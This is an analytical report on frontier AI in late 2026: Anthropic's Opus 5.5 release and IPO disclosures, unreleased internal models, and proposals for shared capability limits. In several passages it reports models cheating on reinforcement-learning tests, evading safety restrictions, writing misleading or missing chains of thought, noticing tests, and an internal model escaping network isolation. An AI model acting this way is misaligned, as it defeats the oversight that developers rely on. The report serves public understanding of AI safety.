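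The system card for Opus 5.5 covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated research, behaviour as an agent and ordinary misuse, among other subjects. Anthropic had widened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. This breadth is weaker evidence of thorough work than it looks, because a company that publishes a card every month or two has automated most of the tests and has most of the structure ready. Anthropic relied on a risk report it had written in August for its overall view of the danger from misaligned models. It also found that Opus 5.5 often seems to notice when it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, and another month of the same tests would not have solved that problem.

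Anthropic also published unflattering results. In its tests of AI agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model when run without the safeguards Anthropic adds in normal use. It handled long conversations about tracking people and about covert influence campaigns worse than Opus 5 did. More training might have fixed these weaknesses, so they may have remained because Anthropic launched on 22 September. But Anthropic has accepted such trade-offs even when it was not in a hurry, and a company trying to hide a rushed launch would be unlikely to publish these results.

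Anthropic tightened its safeguards with Opus 5.5. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* contrasts the relatively relaxed restrictions on Opus 5 with the protections on Opus 5.5, which match those of Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the model passes most hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and that a new classifier checks what a coding agent is about to do. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity.

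To save time, Anthropic temporarily gave the classifiers a wider safety margin while it worked on reducing false alarms, much as it had launched Fable 5 with overly broad restrictions in June. When Anthropic is in a hurry, it seems to make honest customers put up with more refusals and refine the classifiers later. It loses some goodwill this way, but this is much safer than saving time by leaving the classifiers weak.

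If Astra affected Opus 5.5 at all, it probably affected the price, which a company can change on the morning of a launch without changing any tests. Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% less than for Opus 5 and 60% less than OpenAI charged for Astra. It also cut the price of rereading stored text by 60% and raised subscribers' usage limits. But *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, half the price of Opus 5.5, which launched the same day.

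## What Anthropic told investors about safety and release

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed its prospectus with the US securities regulator. It amended the document on 2 and 10 November, priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and began trading on Nasdaq the next day.

A prospectus is better evidence than a launch announcement of what a company has already done, because investors can sue over false statements in it. Its risk section is a less reliable guide to what the company fears, because lawyers list every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, makes a similar point in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Even so, Anthropic's risk section was long, at 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors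 include blowback from runaway AI*.

### Delay as a business risk

Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. This fits the releases of 2026, since no rule required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April, and it had published no numerical threshold for deciding when Fable 5 was safe to sell.

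The company also warned that caution could cost it money, because safety work might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article also reports that more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Anthropic would keep some of that revenue if it skipped a release, because many customers would stay on the older model. But its customers clearly move to new models quickly, and some would switch to a competitor's.

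Anthropic's most informative disclosure was that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to better protect its model files against theft. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports the delay. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, so delaying it delays every later stage. Anthropic disclosed this before selling any shares, when bad news could still have lowered their price.

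Anthropic warned that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures, and that a serious accident at any of them could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. Shareholders therefore have a financial reason to want safety rules that apply to every developer. They have less reason to want Anthropic to be careful alone, because it would pay for the precautions and could still suffer from a competitor's accident.

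Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He thought the company had played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to look like a normal business. Anthropic admitted that competitive pressure could pull it away from its mission. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* lists this among the threats to the company's culture, along with rapid growth and the departure of senior staff.

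Anthropic had been trying to please customers before it filed for its IPO. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the models Anthropic released on 1 September would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users' hacking-related sessions about 60% less often. Anthropic had promised in June to narrow its overly broad classifiers, though the timing also suits a company preparing to sell shares. Fewer interruptions weaken protection only if the classifiers also miss dangerous requests more often.

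### The research threshold

Anthropic's plans depend on using its Claude models to speed up its own research. Mowshowitz calls this the core of the business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the effort fails. Anthropic also warned investors that faster research could take AI "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

The company revised one risk factor on this subject twice in 15 days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the three versions.

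| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently" meet a threshold in its safety policy |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

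The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's unpublished August risk report implied that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The November decision rested partly on forecasts that outsiders cannot check.

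Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay a model use this same threshold, but they apply only if Anthropic also has strong evidence about its competitors, so meeting the threshold did not trigger a pause. The company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". It also said it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

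Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned of it from an amendment to a share prospectus, nine days before trading began. Anthropic's duty to inform investors brought out this important safety information sooner than its own safety reporting did.

### Who can overrule shareholders

People who buy Anthropic's shares get very little control over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of share, some of which carry votes but no claim on profits. The table shows who holds which powers and how they might use them in a dispute over a delay.

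| Who | Formal power | How they could protect a delay | How they could end one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board of a public benefit corporation | Must balance shareholders' financial interests, the people the company affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly | Accept lower profits for the sake of safety | Decide that the balance favours release |
| Seven co-founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% of ordinary votes, including votes for the directors whom the Trust does not choose | Outvote shareholders who want a launch | Launch the model as managers, and outvote shareholders who object |
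| Long-Term Benefit Trust, through Class T shares | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | Replace directors who want to rush | Appoint directors who want to release |
| Public investors, through Class A shares | One vote per share | Keep their shares and support the managers | Sell their shares or campaign for a launch |

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may delay a release even if the delay costs it money, but its status does not require it to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the board's duty to balance profit with other interests, so people a dangerous model might harm cannot sue under it to stop a release. Investors who bought shares had fair warning that profit would not always come first, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's status could lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

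The founders' share gives stronger protection against investors. An investor who bought every Class A share would still have less than half of the ordinary votes. But the founders can also use their votes to defend a hasty launch, so the share protects a delay only while they want one. The share will eventually expire as founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company after that.

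The Trust is meant to consist of people with no financial stake in Anthropic, which makes it the most natural defender of an unpopular delay. But replacing directors takes time, and a company can decide to launch a model in days. The Trust's right under Anthropic's safety policy to approve certain risk reports may therefore matter more in practice. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

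The founders can also overrule the Trust if they have the employees' support. Employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters. Mowshowitz reports that each employee's voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This weakens their personal motive to vote for whatever raises the share price, even though the offering made thousands of them millionaires.

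Public investors can still put pressure on Anthropic by selling their shares, because a lower share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Large customers may have more influence than any of these investors because they can take their business elsewhere. Newmoney reports that five customers supplied 25% of revenue, or about $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026.

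### How much computing Anthropic has promised to buy

Press reports on the filing gave very different totals for Anthropic's computing commitments, partly because reporters had to add up the contracts themselves. Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in October, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* points out. Reporters also counted different things. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, citing Reuters, gives a ten-year total, while Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* adds up the contracts with seven named suppliers. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its own total on 2 November.

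| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---:|---|---|
| $417 billion | Yeni Şafak | Payments that Anthropic owes whatever happens to its business |
| About $450 billion | Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel |
| $518 billion | 24 Chasa | Commitments over ten years, about 80% of them fixed |
| About $637 billion | Kahawatungu | Contracts with named suppliers, some at their maximum value |
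| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All computing commitments in the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |

Most of these figures are compatible. Eighty per cent of $518 billion is $414 billion, almost exactly Yeni Şafak's total for fixed payments. Yeni Şafak says its total could nearly double with cancellable and planned contracts, which would bring it to about $800 billion. The $895.4 billion figure is more recent and covers more agreements. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements without fixed amounts.

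The fixed payments matter most in judging the cost of a delay, because Anthropic could cancel or reduce some of the others if its sales fell short of expectations. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take about six years to bring in $417 billion in revenue.

### What a delay would cost

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter and slightly above the $16.8 billion that the press had reported before the amendment. But the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed this mainly to $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts and a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations.

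Fixed costs magnify the effect of lost sales. Anthropic keeps an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of sales. If its other costs had stayed the same, 10% less revenue in the third quarter would have reduced its income by about $1.4 billion and more than tripled its operating loss to about $2 billion.

Anthropic says short-term computing capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under a multi-year contract. Long contracts can therefore save the company money, but they make any later delay more expensive because the capacity is harder to give up.

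Suppose withholding a model for three months kept revenue flat for a quarter when it would otherwise have grown another 47%. Anthropic would lose about $7.9 billion in sales, or $6.7 billion after the savings from serving fewer requests. If growth then resumed at the old rate, revenue in each later quarter would also be about a third lower than without the delay. Growth that fast cannot last, so this is a pessimistic estimate, but it shows why a developer might fear losing customers permanently more than losing one quarter's sales.

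Delaying training costs less than delaying a release, because the company can keep selling its existing models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one set of contracts with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December. Six weeks of that capacity costs about $4.3 billion. Anthropic would waste that money only if the chips sat idle, and a company with more demand than it can serve could use them to serve customers instead.

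Anthropic can afford losses of this size. On 30 June it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, or $131.7 billion in total. The three-month delay in the example would use up about 5% of that in its first quarter. The share offering then raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

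With no revenue, Anthropic's $211 billion in reserves would pay for about two years of its five largest computing contracts, at their full average cost of $103 billion a year. The money would run out sooner because Anthropic would also have to pay its staff and other suppliers. Anthropic could therefore afford a delay of a few months, but a pause of several years would require it to keep selling older models or renegotiate its contracts.

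Lenders could also apply pressure long before Anthropic ran out of money. Anthropic warned that slow growth could increase the risk of defaulting on its financing agreements, and Mowshowitz reports that its bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. In 2023, Anthropic promised that it would be able to afford a pause. It has the cash to keep that promise, but each new fixed contract shortens the pause it could afford.

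### The critics and Anthropic's reply

On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral promise to pause. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Center for AI Safety, November 2026).

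The prospectus supports the factual part of this charge. Anthropic told investors that it was using AI to speed up its research and that this research might advance faster than its safety work. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Whether this makes Anthropic unsafe depends partly on what would happen if it stopped, and the signatories probably disagree about that. They included AI safety researchers as well as accelerationists, who want faster AI development.

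The prospectus does not oblige Anthropic to delay any release. In a risk factor, a company tells investors what might go wrong, and disclosing that safety could reduce revenue is not a promise to accept the reduction. The disclosure does make a later delay easier to defend, because shareholders will find it hard to argue that they were not warned.

Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic can check the training delay. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei publicly described the delay as a safety measure, and Lotz (2026) reported this as news in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. But outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see the new one, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November,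 ten days before the listing.

Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The blog's doubts about how much Anthropic gave up by waiting are more persuasive. If the company needed those weeks anyway to finish its security work or prepare its computers, it lost little.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October Amodei answered criticism from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. One was holding back Mythos from February to June, which Amodei thought had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that a six-week training delay is very substantial when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months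 apart. Amodei also said that no security incident had forced the delay.

On the day of the listing he went further than the prospectus, saying that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure." Critics can quote this public promise if Anthropic later rushes a launch, but it would be hard to prove that the company had broken it, because the promise doesn't specify how confident the company must be.

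### What the share price can show

Anthropic sold its shares above the range it had first suggested, so the 93 pages of risks and the Center for AI Safety's statement had not put off enough investors to make the offering fail. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $97.17, which was 17% above the offer price but 13% below the opening price.

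That fall came on a day when both main US share indexes lost more than 2%. The indexes reached seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. A scandal at Nvidia had unsettled investors in AI companies, and newly listed shares often swing widely anyway. The fall is therefore no evidence that investors had second thoughts about safety.

On 30 November, when Amodei's training delay made headlines, the shares rose about 7%. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost, but the rise does not show this. The delay had been in the prospectus since October, so the price may already have reflected it. MSCI also added Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

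The effect of a short delay on Anthropic's share price would be hard to detect even on a quiet day. If investors discount future profits by 10% a year, a six-week delay that postponed all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks and did no other damage would reduce the company's value by about 1.1%. That is about $19 billion, based on its value of $1.75 trillion at the first day's close. The company had lost about $250 billion in value between that day's opening and close. Only a delay that threatened Anthropic's position among its competitors would be likely to stand out from such movements.

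Investors cannot yet make the same comparison for OpenAI. In June, Axios expected OpenAI's prospectus to be public by the time Anthropic set its price, but Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI now plans to wait until 2027 and see how the market receives Anthropic. OpenAI's April memo to investors promoted its advantage in computing. In a prospectus, the company would also have to disclose its risks, including what its safety commitments might cost investors.

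## Research models kept inside the labs and proposals for common limits

By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were each using research models stronger than anything they sold. Some people at both companies doubted that these models could ever be released safely, and both companies had delayed some of their work. OpenAI argued that a developer who waits alone loses ground to rivals, and proposed common limits so that nobody would gain by rushing.

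### What the unreleased models had done

An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recalls former mathematicians on the staff watching answers to questions they had long thought about arrive one after another in a chat thread.

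Results like these show customers, such as drug companies and chip designers, that a developer has a much better model than any they can rent. Customers may doubt the developer's benchmark scores, but other mathematicians can check a proof. Customers still don't know how often the better model failed or how much computing its successes took, so they may overestimate what they are missing.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures showing the size of the gap. They include scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 lists them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

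| Anthropic model | Month in 2026 | Who could use it | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Internal model | August | Staff | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | General public | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | Staff | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | General public | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | Staff | 186.3 |

The best internal model was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, a bigger gap than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's September model, still unreleased in December, also scored higher than the one the company released in November. Anthropic may have held it back out of caution, or because it was unfinished or too expensive to serve.

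Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, citing caution and speaking of "costly delays". Tech Trenches describes a narrower hold, on some newer models until the classifiers against misuse improve, and points out that the products Anthropic needed to sell that quarter had arrived on schedule.

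### What employees told Axios

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at both companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

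Part of the trouble came from reinforcement learning. A model that earns rewards for passing tests can learn to cheat on them, and more capable models are better at cheating, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Monitoring had also become harder. Safety staff had relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, but the most advanced models sometimes left out that reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it.

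Some staff thought researchers could fix these problems, some wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also told Axios they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. The spokesperson cited a pretraining delay that Anthropic had already disclosed to investors.

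Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how many of the companies' thousands of employees share these views, and some of the sources may not work at either company. Their technical worries are easier to believe because senior researchers had raised similar ones under their own names. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes Pachocki's view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. The charge against the executives is harder to test, but at least two decisions OpenAI had made that autumn are relevant to it.

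### OpenAI's autumn delays

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk reports that an internal research model had broken out of its network isolation. OpenAI now requires its training environments for frontier models to be cut off from the internet, and it assesses risks at several stages of development. The September pause was its second announced pause in about two months, after the one in August.

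On 28 September, during that month's pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

The halted rollout counts against the claim that executives always put profit first, because researchers' objections held up a commercial product. The pause is weaker evidence because OpenAI needed to find out how a model had escaped its restrictions, and carrying on would have risked another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

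Neither decision stopped OpenAI from selling new models. It launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, two days into the pause, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. The 11 days still mattered because OpenAI's rivals were close behind, and a delay of that length would use up about an eighth of a three-month lead. OpenAI later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

### Selling results instead of access

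Some people in the debate favour a course between general release and keeping a model entirely internal. Business Today describes it as offering the most advanced systems only through products for business, science and mathematics. A developer's own staff could run the model and sell its output, such as a proof, a chip layout or a list of promising drug molecules. Or the developer could sell a narrow program that uses the model but accepts only certain kinds of request.

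Either would bring in revenue from a model the developer considers too dangerous to release, which would ease pressure from investors. Customers would get some of the benefit, though a bank that wanted the model to search its software for flaws would have to hand over its code.

Selling only a model's results removes most of the risk that customers pose. A buyer who receives a finished chip layout cannot ask for a working exploit, send hundreds of variations of a forbidden request, or collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. Selling access to a program limited to one subject protects less, because users may find a way to reach the general model underneath. Some subjects are also dangerous in themselves. A program that designs proteins, for example, could help a customer make a medicine or a toxin.

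The buyer also has to be able to trust the result. Software can check a formal proof even if a misaligned model wrote it. No comparable check exists for a large computer program, where such a model could hide a deliberate flaw, and a new drug needs years of trials. Mathematics is therefore probably the safest product to sell this way, but few companies will pay much for it.

The model would still run inside the company, where it can cause harm without involving any customer. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and the model that broke its network isolation in September was also internal. Anyone who stole the model's files would get all of its abilities, even if the products built on it were narrow.

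This arrangement would also turn some customers into competitors. A developer whose model designs good drugs could sell the designs to a drug company or patent them itself. If the developer had promised never to sell general access, the drug company could not respond by using the same model.

### The gap between insiders and everyone else

A developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one, which probably helps explain why Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included, because someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

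If developers stopped releasing their best models, outsiders would lose their main way of noticing such changes. Governments would have less warning of new dangers, and companies would have less time to prepare. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the computing that developers spend on making AI more capable. They exempt outside access from the limit, partly because it spreads both power and information about what models can do.

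Anthropic has set one small limit on internal use, a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. Tech Trenches objects that safety research is exempt and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

Independent evaluators could tell the public about models it cannot use. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models during training and internal use. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

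Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture and will pay it at least $1 billion over five years. Constantin notes in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026) that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. With that much business at stake, Accenture has a reason to avoid a harsh verdict. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from a shared fund or a government, but said neither source existed yet.

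Even an independent evaluator may be unable to publish its evidence. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and then redacted much of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers cannot check some of METR's most important findings.

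### A limit measured by perplexity

In his essay of 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models better. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate perplexity, a tester takes the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, finds their geometric mean, and divides 1 by it. For *n* tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

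perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose two models predict the same four tokens.

| | First token | Second | Third | Fourth | Perplexity | Log-perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weaker model | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.83 | 1.04 |
| Stronger model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.69 |

The stronger model's perplexity of 2 means that its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for its internal code. The middle column below assumes that he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

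| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, which nobody can yet name |

Pachocki argued for using perplexity as the measure because new abilities have kept appearing as it fell, though nobody predicted which would appear at which level. Ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, become useless once models solve them. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins. He feared that, as soon as 2027, AI could improve pretraining too quickly for monitoring to keep up. One condition for passing a limit might be a replacement for reading the chain of thought.

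A limit at 0.70 would soon affect OpenAI. 凤凰网 reported that the company's unreleased November model had reached 0.732, nearly halfway from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to that limit. But PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki set no first limit and no date.

He admitted several weaknesses. Developers test on different text, perplexity does not correspond to any useful task, and it misses improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so small gains near that floor could bring large jumps in ability. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that models divide text into tokens differently, which also changes the score. He still considers the measure very useful.

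### Altman and Brockman's version

On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises its two principles. The first is that developers should limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, because even a system that shares human aims could be beyond human control. They should raise the limit as safeguards and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

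Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. With a common limit, a developer that stopped there would know that its rivals had to stop there too. It could then spend a few months on monitoring without expecting a rival to launch a stronger model in the meantime.

That assurance depends on a reliable way to check it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would verify that developers respect it, and what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. OpenAI's scores also come from private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. A company that doubted its rival's figures would have the same reason to keep going as it has today.

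### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's essay, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considered loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit.

His first objection is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He illustrated this with OpenAI's own models.

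| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also expects developers to distort the measure once it determines what they may build. A company could change the last phase of pretraining so that the model's loss looks worse, then recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. The company would sacrifice almost nothing, because customers do not pay for a low loss. To make the finished model look worse on a test of its abilities, however, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could discover the lie.

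A limit on pretraining could also push developers towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, the method that Axios's sources blamed for teaching models to cheat. Kaplan compared four recent Claude models given the same training after pretraining. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell as model size increased, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

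This last argument has the least evidence behind it. Four models from one company are a small sample, and Kaplan acknowledged that Fable 5.2 was also the best of them at noticing tests, so it may only have behaved better while being watched. He also conceded Pachocki's main worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, but replied that the models used as monitors can improve too.

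The first objection would defeat a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. He also wants embedded evaluators, and a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor. The two companies' positions are therefore closer than their exchange suggests. Anthropic's best internal model had a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732, but the companies measured loss on different text, so the figures do not show which model predicts better, and a common limit would first require a common test.

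Measuring training compute would be simpler but would miss many of these models. McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### Other ways to reduce the cost of waiting

A limit could instead apply to how developers use their computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and then shift much of it from research on new abilities to serving customers and safety work. In their example, the share for research on new abilities falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the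 fastest phase of AI progress by about a year.

This would cost a developer less than a simple pause, because it could sell the computing power it moved. Deciding what counts as research on new abilities is difficult, and a developer could relabel some of that work as product development. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count too much work as research than too little.

Developers also worry that Chinese companies would overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If US companies held each model for another six months before release, Chinese companies would also wait longer for new models to copy, so the true gap might stay the same. US companies would lose revenue, though not all of it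 would go to Chinese rivals. But delaying release would not slow progress inside the labs, and it would leave the public further behind.

### What competition law allows

Competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back better products, because such agreements harm customers. In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, identifies four ways cooperation between AI developers could raise competition concerns: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing sensitive information.

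The common-limits proposals raise at least two of these concerns. A promise not to build models beyond a certain perplexity restricts output, and exchanging loss figures lets each company see how far its rivals have got. OpenAI said it had hesitated to publish its figures for this reason. Publishing them looks less like collusion than passing them privately to Anthropic. An independent evaluator that announced only whether a company had crossed the limit would reveal less than either.

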